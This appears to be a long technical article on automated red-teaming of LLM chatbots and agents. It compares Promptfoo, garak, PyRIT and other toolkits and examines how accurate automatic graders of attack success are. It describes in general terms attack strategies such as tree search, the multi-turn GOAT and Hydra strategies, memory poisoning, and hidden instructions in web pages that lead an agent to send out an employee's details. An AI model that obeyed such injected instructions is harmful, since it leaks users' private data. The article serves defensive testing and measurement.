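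Tree search, which garak offers as TAP, develops several versions of a prompt at once. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) added a step to save queries, in which a model assesses the new prompts and discards the unpromising ones before they are sent to the target. Suppose the attacker model writes three versions of the salary request, then three variations on each, then three variations on each of those. Sending them all would take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 queries, while sending only the best three at each stage would take nine. This works well only if the model assesses the prompts accurately, because a discarded prompt might have worked.

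Promptfoo's *Tree-based Jailbreaks Strategy* is based on that paper, but it describes the later branches as responses to "hypothetical" answers. If so, those branches depend partly on guesses about the chatbot and are less adaptive than a search that uses only real answers.

### Conversations and memory

Other strategies spread the attack over several messages. Promptfoo includes Crescendo, which escalates gradually and is also available in PyRIT, and two strategies that choose their next step more freely.

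Researchers at Meta designed GOAT ("Generative Offensive Agent Tester") to imitate how ordinary users exploit conversations, which most automated methods didn't do (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, 2025). The attacker model receives plain-language descriptions of several known techniques and can combine them. Each turn, it analyses the target's previous reply, picks a technique and writes the next message (Sauter, *Introducing GOAT*). If the company chatbot responds to a request for a colleague's file with a summary of the privacy policy, the attacker model might ask for an invented example of such a file instead.

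Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* page cites success rates of 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. Both models are old, and the rates count a goal as achieved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Promptfoo's conversations run for up to five turns by default, and a user who runs only one conversation per goal should expect a lower rate.

Hydra, which Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list as a November 2025 addition, also reuses information from one conversation in later ones. In an article on this kind of memory, Promptfoo gives the example of an attacker model that found a patient's ID number in one part of a medical system and used it to query the prescription records. With the company chatbot, Hydra might obtain a colleague's employee number while testing one rule, then use it in a later conversation to ask for the colleague's leave record.

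Real attackers also learn as they go, so memory makes the scan more realistic. But it makes the results harder to analyse, because the tests are no longer independent. The attacker has more information in the 20th conversation than in the first. Adding a plugin or reordering the existing ones may change which later attacks succeed. The usual confidence intervals assume independent tests, so they can be too narrow here.

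Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* page describes two modes. By default, Hydra sends the whole conversation each time and can remove a refused message, up to ten times. In the other mode, the chatbot stores the conversation and Hydra sends only the newest message, so it can't remove earlier messages. As with PyRIT's version of Crescendo, results that depend on removing refusals may overstate what an employee could do in the chat window.

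A chatbot can also use up a multi-turn attack's turns by asking questions. If the company chatbot always asks which department the user works in, that takes one of GOAT's five turns, or more if the attacker model answers badly. The chatbot may then score well just because it asks a lot of questions. To counter this, Promptfoo's "unblocking" feature supplies a plausible answer. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* page says the feature is off by default to save time and money, and suggests it for customer-service bots and others that need background information.

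### What the success figures mean

Promptfoo rates its strategies by cost and by "ASR Increase", the amount by which each is supposed to raise the attack success rate. Some of the ratings are:

| Strategy | Cost | ASR increase |
|---|---|---|
| camelCase (removes spaces, capitalises words) | low | 0–5% |
| Base64 | low | 20–30% |
| GCG | high | 0–10% |
| Mischievous user (persistent but unskilled) | high | 10–20% |
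| Iterative refinement | high | 60–80% |
| Tree search | high | 60–80% |
| Meta-agent | high | 70–90% |
| GOAT | high | 70–90% |
| Hydra | high | 70–90% |

Promptfoo doesn't publish the experiments behind these figures with the table. It doesn't specify the models, attack goals, grader or number of attempts.

The word "increase" is also ambiguous. If 10% of plain requests succeed, an increase of 20–30% could mean a new rate of 12–13%, or 30–40% if the figures are percentage points. For Hydra, the two readings give 17–19% and 80–100%. Percentage points can't be right in general, because if 40% of plain requests already succeeded, Hydra would raise the rate to 110–130%. But a relative increase would make Hydra surprisingly weak for its cost. The figures may be rough success rates rather than increases.

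The order is more believable than the numbers. Attacks that adapt to the target's answers should beat fixed encodings, and GCG is much less effective against a closed chatbot because it is a white-box method. A tester can get more reliable figures by running a few strategies on the same 50 requests and comparing them with the basic strategy.

The cost ratings are also inconsistent. Iterative refinement is rated "high" in the main table, "medium" on its own page and "low" in the comparison on Hydra's page. Counting messages is more useful. For 20 requests, the basic strategy sends the chatbot 20 messages and iterative refinement sends up to 80. Hydra sends up to 200, or more if the messages it removes don't count towards the limit of ten turns. Calls to the attacker model and the grader are extra. Promptfoo recommends trying the conversation strategies on a small number of tests first.

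### Testing what an agent does

If the company chatbot can also look up and change records, the tester has to check its actions as well as its words. Promptfoo borrows two categories of test from web service security, and an agent can pass one and fail the other. A "broken object level authorization" (BOLA) test checks whether the agent will give the user a record that belongs to someone else, such as a colleague's leave balance. A "broken function level authorization" (BFLA) test checks whether the agent will carry out a function that the user's role doesn't allow, such as changing a salary.

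The agent's final answer may not show what it did. It could call the salary function with a colleague's number, receive the figure, and then tell the employee that it can't share such information. A grader that sees only the reply would pass the agent. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* guide therefore explains how to record a trace, a log of the functions the agent called, any filters that were triggered, and any errors. The grader can receive a summary of this log. Developers usually have to add code to their agent to record these steps.

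If the tester turns on tracing, compatible attacks also receive the summary by default. One of Promptfoo's tests used an agent with a content filter followed by a check of the user's permissions. Every attack seemed to fail in the same way, but the traces showed that the filter blocked hostile wording, while innocent wording passed the filter and failed only at the permissions check. The attack could then use innocent wording and concentrate on the permissions. An employee typing into the chat window would not have these traces. For a first black-box test, Promptfoo suggests withholding them from the attack but still giving them to the grader.

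A tester can also examine one part of the agent alone. Another of Promptfoo's examples is an HR bot whose user, an engineer, may look up only their own salary and address. The sample code runs only the step in which the agent selects a function, then sends the selection to the grader. That output has to include the employee number as well as the function's name. Without the number, the grader can't apply the rule, because "get_salary" is allowed for the engineer's own record but forbidden for anyone else's.

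Promptfoo also tests for indirect prompt injection. For agents that browse the web, the strategy "indirect-web-pwn" creates realistic pages with hidden instructions. Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot for current mileage rates, and the page it finds contains an instruction to include the employee's details in a request to another website. If the chatbot obeys, the employee may see only a correct mileage rate, but a trace would show the request. Promptfoo has similar tests for instructions hidden in a company's own documents.

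Some agents also remember facts between conversations, and an attacker can try to corrupt that memory. The test for this first gives the agent something to remember, such as the name of the manager who approves an employee's expenses. It then sends a message intended to alter the memory, and finally asks an ordinary question that depends on it. If the agent names the wrong manager, the attack has worked.

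Promptfoo recommends enforcing permissions in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to follow them. If the salary database rejects every request for someone else's record, the wording of a prompt can't change the result. A trace may still show that the chatbot requested a colleague's salary. That behavior is worth fixing, but it is much less serious than a leak, and a tester should record attempts and leaks separately.

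### What runs on Promptfoo's servers

The promise on the project's code page that "your prompts never leave your machine" applies to ordinary tests, but not to a default red-team scan. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* page, the program always contacts the target directly from the user's computer, but without an OpenAI key or a suitable ChatGPT login, it uses Promptfoo's servers to write the tests and grade the answers. It sends those servers the application's purpose, the test settings and the user's email address. For grading, it also sends the prompt and the chatbot's reply, including any private data the test extracted, such as a real colleague's salary.

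If the user supplies an OpenAI key, the program sends this material through the user's own OpenAI account instead. The data still leaves the company, and since the acquisition it goes to OpenAI either way. The tester can choose another provider or run a model on the company's own computers, but Promptfoo warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases.

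Some strategies and plugins work only with the remote service. The strategies include GOAT, Hydra, the meta-agent, GCG and the composite jailbreak, which combines several known techniques. Two of these are among the three default strategies. Base64, plain iterative refinement, tree search and Crescendo work without the remote service. For the company chatbot, the rbac plugin can run locally, but the BOLA and BFLA plugins can't. A company that turns the remote service off therefore gets a weaker scan. Promptfoo also considers the attacks that most local models write to be low quality, though it has fewer reservations about local grading.

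Turning off remote generation doesn't stop all traffic either. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* page says that the offline settings are no substitute for a firewall, and recommends network controls or the paid on-premises version for a system that must be fully isolated. For most companies, a simpler precaution is to test a copy of the chatbot that contains only invented employees. A leak then exposes no real employee's data, and the tester can still see exactly what leaked.

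The remote service also makes scans harder to repeat, because a user can keep an old version of the program on their own computer but not an old version of the attacker on Promptfoo's servers. If Hydra succeeds on 10% of its goals in March and 20% in June, the chatbot may have become worse or Hydra may have improved. A company that kept the March version of its chatbot can run Hydra against both versions in June, and similar success rates would suggest that the attacker had changed. The free service also limits the number of requests to the target, and Promptfoo counts these requests even when the tester supplies the models.

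### One answer, two purposes

Promptfoo's *About the Grader* page describes the grader as a language model, GPT-5 by default, that receives the purpose, the chatbot's answer and a rubric (a list of criteria for the fault being tested). It returns a pass or a failure, a score from 0 to 1, and a reason. A score of 1 means the chatbot fully resisted the attack. In garak and PyRIT, a score of 1 usually means the attack succeeded, so anyone who combines their results with Promptfoo's has to reverse one set of scores.

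Suppose a basic employee asks who can approve an expense claim this month, and the company chatbot answers: "Priya is on parental leave until March 3, so Tom is approving her team's claims." The grader might respond like this:

| | Detailed purpose | "This is a company chatbot for employees." |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | fail | pass |
| Score | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reason | reveals a colleague's leave to a basic employee | gives a helpful answer to a work question |

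Both verdicts are reasonable given the information the grader had. Nothing in the vague purpose implies that an employee's leave is private, so the grader misses the attack. The vague purpose can also cause false alarms. If the chatbot quotes the travel policy in full, the grader may mistake it for a confidential document. Promptfoo calls both mistakes "false positives", which is confusing because the term normally covers only false alarms.

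Even the detailed purpose is ambiguous. It forbids "information about other employees", which was surely meant to cover things like salaries and home addresses. But the fact that Tom approves expenses is also information about another employee, so a strict grader would fail the answer "Ask Tom in finance", although any company would want its chatbot to say this.

Using the same text to write the attacks and grade the answers also carries a risk. Suppose contractors use the chatbot too and aren't allowed to see the company's plans for employee benefits, but the purpose doesn't mention contractors. Nothing would prompt the attacker model to write a request from a contractor, and if one turned up anyway, the grader would probably pass the answer. The report would look clean because the omission affected both steps. Someone who knows the company should therefore check the purpose for missing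 users and rules before the scan, since the results are unlikely to reveal them.

### Correcting the grader

A tester can add written guidance to a plugin, and this guidance overrides the standard rubric where the two conflict. For the company chatbot, the tester might specify that sharing colleagues' names and work duties is acceptable, but sharing their pay, health, leave or home addresses is not. "Ask Tom in finance" now passes, while the answer about Priya's leave still fails.

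The tester can also supply graded examples, each of which needs an answer, a verdict, a score and a reason. Promptfoo's own samples include "I've booked your flight to Paris" as a failure, for an application that mustn't make bookings. Examples can apply to every plugin or only to one. Those that apply to every plugin need care. For instance, "Sorry, I can't do that" shouldn't always pass, because an agent might write it after it has already looked up a colleague's salary.

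The most useful examples are borderline cases. The answer about Priya would improve the grader more than a list of salaries, which the grader would mark as a failure even without an example. Any check of the grader against human verdicts, like the one for PyRIT's scorers, should use other answers, since the grader may be accurate only on the examples it was given.

Users can also open the results, read the grader's reasons and change individual verdicts. This makes the report more accurate, but correcting only the failures biases the attack success rate downward. Suppose the grader fails 20 of 100 answers and a person finds that five of those are false alarms. The reported rate falls to 15%. If the grader also missed six attacks among the 80 passes, the correct rate is 21%, so the original 20% was closer. Promptfoo also advises updating the purpose when the same mistake recurs, which addresses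 the cause instead of correcting each result.

### Retesting after each change

Developers often run automatic tests whenever someone changes a program, and block the change if a test fails. A Promptfoo scan can be one of these tests. A sample script in Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* guide runs a scan, calculates the attack success rate, and blocks the change if the rate is above 15%.

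With 40 tests, this threshold lets through a chatbot that fails six of them. The script counts a leaked salary the same as a mildly indiscreet remark. A company would do better to block any change that causes a serious failure and use a percentage threshold only for minor ones.

The script also divides the failures by the number of tests that received a verdict, which leaves out errors because Promptfoo counts them separately. If 35 of the 40 tests produce an error and the other five pass, the attack success rate is 0% and the change goes through. Gonzales raises a related problem for teams that still rely on OpenAI's retired Evals, where a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed. The script should therefore require a minimum number of completed tests.

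Promptfoo's "retry" strategy adds inputs that previously succeeded against a target to the next scan of that target, according to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* page. If a question about expense claims once revealed a colleague's leave dates to an employee, later scans can repeat it. The program identifies the target by its label, so if a team renames its chatbot, the strategy will probably no longer find the chatbot's past failures.

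Retry and a percentage threshold don't work well together. Suppose a scan of 40 new inputs finds four failures, a rate of 10%, and nobody changes the chatbot. The next scan finds four failures among 40 new inputs and retries the four old inputs, which all fail again. The rate is now 8/44, or 18%, and the script blocks a change even though the chatbot is no worse. Reporting old and new tests separately avoids this.

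Even without retry, the standard command generates new inputs when the configuration changes, so some of the difference between two scans may come from the inputs. Promptfoo recommends rerunning the saved tests when comparing scans. This works well for fixed inputs, but a conversation strategy still generates most of its messages during the scan.

For the most important faults, a tester can replace the grader with an exact check on the trace. In Promptfoo's example, an agent once refunded an order without confirming who owned it. The new test repeats the request and fails if the agent calls the refund function with that order number. A similar test for the company chatbot would fail if the chatbot looked up a particular colleague's salary. Such a test takes little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same trace, but it would miss a lookup of a different colleague's salary. A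 better version would fail on any employee number except the user's own.

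## Two experiments on how often automatic graders are wrong

The success rates that toolkits report depend on their graders, and the usual way to check a grader is to have people label the same answers. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research used this method to test the built-in graders of four tools. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used it in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) to test eight graders that are common in research papers.

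### Four tools on four models

The Fujitsu team published its comparison in October 2024. It ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Command R and Mistral Small, using about 5,000 prompts. Each tool graded the answers to its own attacks, and people then labelled 1,045 of the attacks and answers.

Giskard is made by a company of the same name. As with Promptfoo, the tester describes the application. In some of Giskard's tests, one language model turns this description into a list of requirements for a good answer, a second writes inputs meant to make the application violate them, and a third grades the application's answers against the list.

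Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests models that write code. One of its tests gives the model the ten lines before a known piece of insecure code and checks whether the model reproduces the flaw. The grader is a set of rules, written by Meta's security experts, that search the model's code for insecure patterns.

The tools' attacks overlap only partly, so the team sorted about 35 attack types into five groups. The table below shows the lowest and highest success rates across the four models, and the average of what the paper calls the grader's "margin of error". The last column corrects a probable misprint.

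| Tool | Attacks | Prompts | Success rate | "Margin of error" | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 15% | 15% |
| garak | gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.1% | 12% |
| garak | context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 17% | 17% |
| garak | code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 16% | 16% |
| PyRIT | jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 6% | 7% |
| PyRIT | multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 10% | 17% |
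| Giskard | jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 9% | 9% |
| Giskard | context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 9% | 14% |
| CyberSecEval | code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 19% | 19% |
| CyberSecEval | jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 13% | 13% |

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak has the highest-quality attacks, but the success rates are weak evidence for this. On Command R, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 73% of the time and PyRIT's 8%, but the two tools sent different prompts and used different graders. PyRIT's multi-turn rates also come from only 20 conversations. One of these rates is 31%, which would be 6.2 conversations out of 20, so the team may have averaged several runs.

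### What the "margin of error" means

Brokman and colleagues use "margin of error" to mean the unreliability of a grader, rather than the usual uncertainty from taking a sample, as in an opinion poll. The main text of their paper gives no formula, but they explain that the largest value, 26.4% for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R, corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The 37% is easier to interpret because it means that, in the worst case, the grader misjudged more than a third of the successful attacks.

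Nine of the values in the original table look too small. For garak's gradient-based attacks on Command R, the table gives 0.12%, compared with 17.2% for jailbreaks. The team labelled only 60 examples of garak's gradient-based attacks, so a single mistake would give 1.7%. The small values are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so 0.12% would mean 12%.

The correction moves PyRIT from first place to second, behind Giskard. The printed values average 8% for PyRIT, 9% for Giskard, 12% for garak and 16% for CyberSecEval, and the paper calls PyRIT's graders the most reliable. The corrected averages are 11% for Giskard, 12% for PyRIT, 15% for garak and 16% for CyberSecEval. The two tools that rely mainly on language models for grading still do better than the two that rely on fixed rules, but the gap is smaller.

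The true error rates may be higher, because the team left out every answer whose success was ambiguous or a matter of opinion.

### Three wrong verdicts

One of Giskard's mistakes came from simple string matching. A jailbreak told a model to play a character without moral standards, and the model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content. Models often call a request unethical when they refuse it, so Giskard's rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and passed the answer.

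PyRIT's language-model grader made a subtler mistake by applying the wrong rule. The attacker asked for two versions of each answer, one normal and one without restrictions, and then asked how to hide one's tracks when visiting restricted websites. The model refused in the normal version and gave advice in the other. The grader noted in its explanation that the second version contained the information, but it counted any refusal as a failed attack. Telling the grader to count an attack as successful if any part of the answer supplies what the attacker wanted would probably have prevented this.

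Language models can also cause false alarms. In one Giskard test, a model correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers. But a language model had written the test's requirements, and one was that answers must include a way for users to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so it failed the test.

### A later test of garak

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with newer versions of the tools. The closest is the same laboratory's test of garak 0.13.2, described in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They ran 25 categories of attack against three newer models and graded about 23,000 answers twice, first with garak's default graders and then with the language model Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, including six where they differed on more than half.

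The team then used GPT-5.2 to decide which verdicts were right. In those 22 categories, garak's graders agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers and Grok 4.1 agreed on 89%. One researcher labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The comparison may slightly favour Grok, because both language models received general instructions about what counts as a success, while many of garak's graders check for something more specific.

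Accuracy varied widely around the 72% average. For requests to write malware, garak's graders were right 21% of the time, and for the "Misleading" probe, which tries to get a model to support false claims, 2% of the time. They were right every time for strings that set off antivirus programs, compared with 98% of the time for Grok.

The result for Misleading also suggests that the 26.4% figure in the earlier comparison, the worst in the 2024 table, may reflect one very bad grader. The Fujitsu team had hand-labelled only two of garak's context and continuation probes, and one was Misleading. On the probe called "Continuation", garak's graders and Grok differed on only 1.3% of answers.

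Replacing garak's graders with Grok in only the few worst categories raised garak's accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Using Grok in every category added $5.25.

### Eight graders on the same answers

Wan and colleagues tested different graders on the same answers. They ran the GCG suffix attack on two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers and counted 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 against Llama 3 (5.0%).

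One of the eight graders was a list of 37 refusal phrases, which counts any answer containing none of them as a successful attack. Three were classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service, and a classifier from the HarmBench test set. The other four were GPT-4o with different instructions. The table's agreement column follows from the counts of missed attacks and false alarms.

| Grader | Success, Llama 2 | Success, Llama 3 | Missed attacks (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Agreement | Kappa |
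|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe/unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 97.9% | 0.76 |
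| GPT-4o, scale of 0–10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 97.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |

For the same 520 answers from Llama 3, the measured success rate ranges from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader. The relative gap is even wider in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), where the HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% of 12 million answers unsafe and another grader labeled 4.4% unsafe.

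The choice of grader can also change which model looks weaker. Llama 2 appears more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 when the HarmBench classifier does the grading, and the reverse is true with OpenAI's moderation service. The human labels show no clear difference between the two models.

A correct total doesn't prove that a grader is accurate. GPT-4o with the five-point scale counted 48 successes, the same number as the human, but 16 of them were false alarms that offset 16 missed attacks.

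All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of which were failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Very large differences between attacks showed up whichever grader was used. Wan and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that removes the part of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse. Its measured success rate was between 66% and 97%, far above GCG's with every grader.

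### Cohen's kappa

Attacks succeeded so rarely that even a useless grader could match the high agreement figures. A grader that called every attack a failure would agree with the human on 992 of the 1,040 answers, or 95.4%, which is more than the 92.3% for OpenAI's moderation service.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

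A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 58 answers (5.6%) and the human flagged 48 (4.6%). If the two had chosen their answers independently, both would have flagged 0.056 × 0.046, or about 0.3% of the answers, and neither would have flagged 0.944 × 0.954, or about 90.1%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 90.3%. The observed agreement was 92.3%, so

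κ = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21.

The always-failure grader has a kappa of exactly 0, because its observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. The best of the eight, GPT-4o given a yes/no question and stated criteria, has a kappa of 0.81.

Kappa doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. The HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with the five-point scale both have a kappa of 0.65, but the classifier's errors were mostly missed attacks, while GPT-4o's were evenly split between the two. Kappa can also be hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 85.2% agreement on whether answers were coherent but a kappa of only 0.24, because almost all the answers were coherent. Counts of missed attacks and false alarms are more useful than percent agreement or kappa.

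### Definitions, errors and cutoffs

Wan and colleagues trace the disagreements to three causes. The first is that graders define harm differently. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o, when asked a yes/no question, treated it as parody. Neither verdict is clearly wrong. OpenAI's service also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 attacks it missed.

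The human labels also depend on how success is defined. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news or insults, the answer had to be capable of causing harm. Researchers often leave such choices to the grader. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five wrote their own.

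Other disagreements were plain errors. OpenAI's moderation service checks the answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 34 Llama 3 answers it wrongly flagged, 32 contained a standard refusal phrase. These errors would not count as successful attacks under any reasonable definition of harm, and they explain why the service made Llama 3 look weaker.

The third cause is the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict. On the five-point scale, counting GPT-4o's scores of 3 or more as successes gives a rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5 in the same ratings, as some published studies do, gives 1.3% and lowers kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. On the scale of 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff moved, because GPT-4o scored most answers close to 0 or 10. Testers should therefore check how the scores are distributed before worrying about the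 exact cutoff.

### How far the results carry over

Both target models are old and small, and so is the GPT-4o grader by current standards. Newer graders probably make fewer plain errors, but disagreements about definitions, such as whether an absurd story counts as fake news, are likely to persist even with better models.

The labels come from one person, the first author, who wrote the criteria after a trial run on other answers. Another person might have labelled the borderline cases differently. A low kappa therefore means a grader disagrees with this person's criteria, which isn't always a mistake.

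There were also only 48 successes. The best grader found 39 of them (81%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 90%), so the small differences between the better graders could easily be chance. All the requests were in English and came from one test set, and the graders came from research papers, so the results don't directly measure the default graders in garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo.

### Why other studies report 94–96% agreement

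Several studies of AI agents report high agreement between people and a language-model grader. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 94% of 100 randomly chosen cases. *SynChain* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, reported 96% agreement on 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, whose graders reached 92% to 98%, but successes were more common in the studies of agents. The attacks in *SIRAJ* eventually succeeded in 63% to 76% of test cases against agents based on GPT-5-mini, the kind the human check covered. For *SynChain*, 96% agreement with a kappa of 0.91 is possible only if about a third or two thirds of the runs were successes. A grader that always answered "failure" would do badly in either study.

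Some studies deliberately oversample successful attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked equal numbers of cases that the grader had labelled successes and failures, and found 94% agreement for one grader and 98% for another. This uses limited labelling time sensibly, but the result doesn't apply directly to a scan in which few attacks succeed.

For example, suppose a grader is right about 94% of successful attacks and 94% of unsuccessful ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers when successes are common and when they are as rare as in Wan and colleagues' experiment:

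| | 500 successes | 46 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes found | 470 | 43 |
| Missed attacks | 30 | 3 |
| False alarms | 30 | 57 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The grader is equally good in both columns. When successes are rare, though, more than half of the answers it flags are false alarms.

A real scan may do better than the second column, because most unsuccessful attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. In Wan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o with the yes/no question raised false alarms on only 0.8% of the unsuccessful attacks. The mix of answers matters even more for string matching. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword grader agreed with people on only 62% of 100 answers, whereas the list of refusal phrases agreed with people on 97% of Wan and colleagues' answers. Judging by the published error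 rates, 38 of the 100 answers were successful attacks. The keyword grader wrongly flagged more than half of the rest, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5% of them and agreed with people on 92% of all 100.

Language-model graders often err by reporting that an attack succeeded when it failed. All four disagreements in *SynChain* were false alarms of this kind, as were all those in *Defense-as-Skill*. These disagreements are too few to show more than a tendency, and the PyRIT team's tests of GPT-4o found scorers that mostly missed attacks.

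### When the easy refusals are gone

Automatic graders are best tested on answers that are neither plain refusals nor full compliance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people judged the answer harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper mistakenly gives this percentage as the share of harmless answers. On a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders were right less than 60% of the time on average.

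One grader had already marked every answer in the data as a successful attack, so the easy refusals were missing, and the result doesn't show that graders are close to guessing in an ordinary scan. But it is a serious warning about attacks that try thousands of variations until a grader reports a success. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 times per request, which gives a grader thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

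High accuracy on one set of answers doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another either. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 answers from its own validation set and on Wan and colleagues' answers. The classifier found 97% of the successful attacks in the first set but only 27 of 48 (56%) in the second. Many of the attacks it missed in the second set involved misinformation, so a difference in definitions probably explains much of the drop.

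Gao also tested three small language models as graders, which detected 6%, 17% and 65% of the successful attacks. "Graded by a language model" therefore means little unless a study names the model. Gao gave the models short, untuned instructions, and better ones might have raised these rates.

Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer made these models reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. This resembles the mistake that PyRIT's grader made in the Fujitsu comparison. In two cases, the refusal also misled one of Gao's human labellers.

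### Better graders

More structured instructions seem to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on 330 answers, of which 73 were successful attacks and none were refusals. Five of the graders used the same language model, so most of the differences between them came from their methods. The grader from the test set JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, while always answering "failure" would have been right 78% of the time. Only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successes, which works out to 30 false alarms among 85.

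The best grader, JADES, was right 95.2% of the time. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the answer deals with each one, and combines the scores. JADES also came first on the second set of answers Mu used, but its own developers had created that set. Its result on the 330 answers is stronger evidence because those answers came from the developers of a competing grader.

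Another approach is to require several graders to agree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five models from different companies judged the answer harmful. This should remove many false alarms, but it also discards any real success that fewer than four models flag. It also can't correct mistakes the models share. Schwinn and colleagues found that for some kinds of request, their graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

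## When two attack success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect grader, a higher attack success rate doesn't always mean a stronger attack or a weaker target. One team may allow a single attempt at each goal while another allows several hundred, and the goals may differ too. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions under which a comparison is valid.

### A rate as an estimate

Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug in a medical trial survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of those patients' chances of survival. An attack success rate is also an estimate, in this case of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a goal from a certain range of goals.

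The threat model defines that probability. It has to specify the attackers' access, the number of attempts they get, the mix of goals they pursue, and what counts as success. For the shop, the probability might be the chance that a customer with no right to a refund gets a promise of one within ten attempts in the chat window.

"Conceptual coherence" requires that the two probabilities be worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, isn't worth comparing with three-year survival on another. "Measurement validity" requires that each rate measure its own probability accurately, so the goals must match the threat model and the grader must apply its rule correctly. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but fixes neither problem.

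Running the same test on both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one developer may have trained its model on the published test questions. Different tests can also give comparable results. For example, a Canadian chatbot needs different test requests in English and French, but the results are comparable if both sets follow the same definition of harm.

### One attempt against 392

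Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts per goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
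| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last line comes from a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, and the suffix attack GCG on Llama 2 13B. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation gives the model an ordinary harmful request under 49 settings for how randomly it picks its words. It takes eight answers at each setting, and a scoring model picks the most promising of the 392 for grading. GCG ran for 500 steps to improve its suffix, but the team graded only one answer, to the request with the final suffix.

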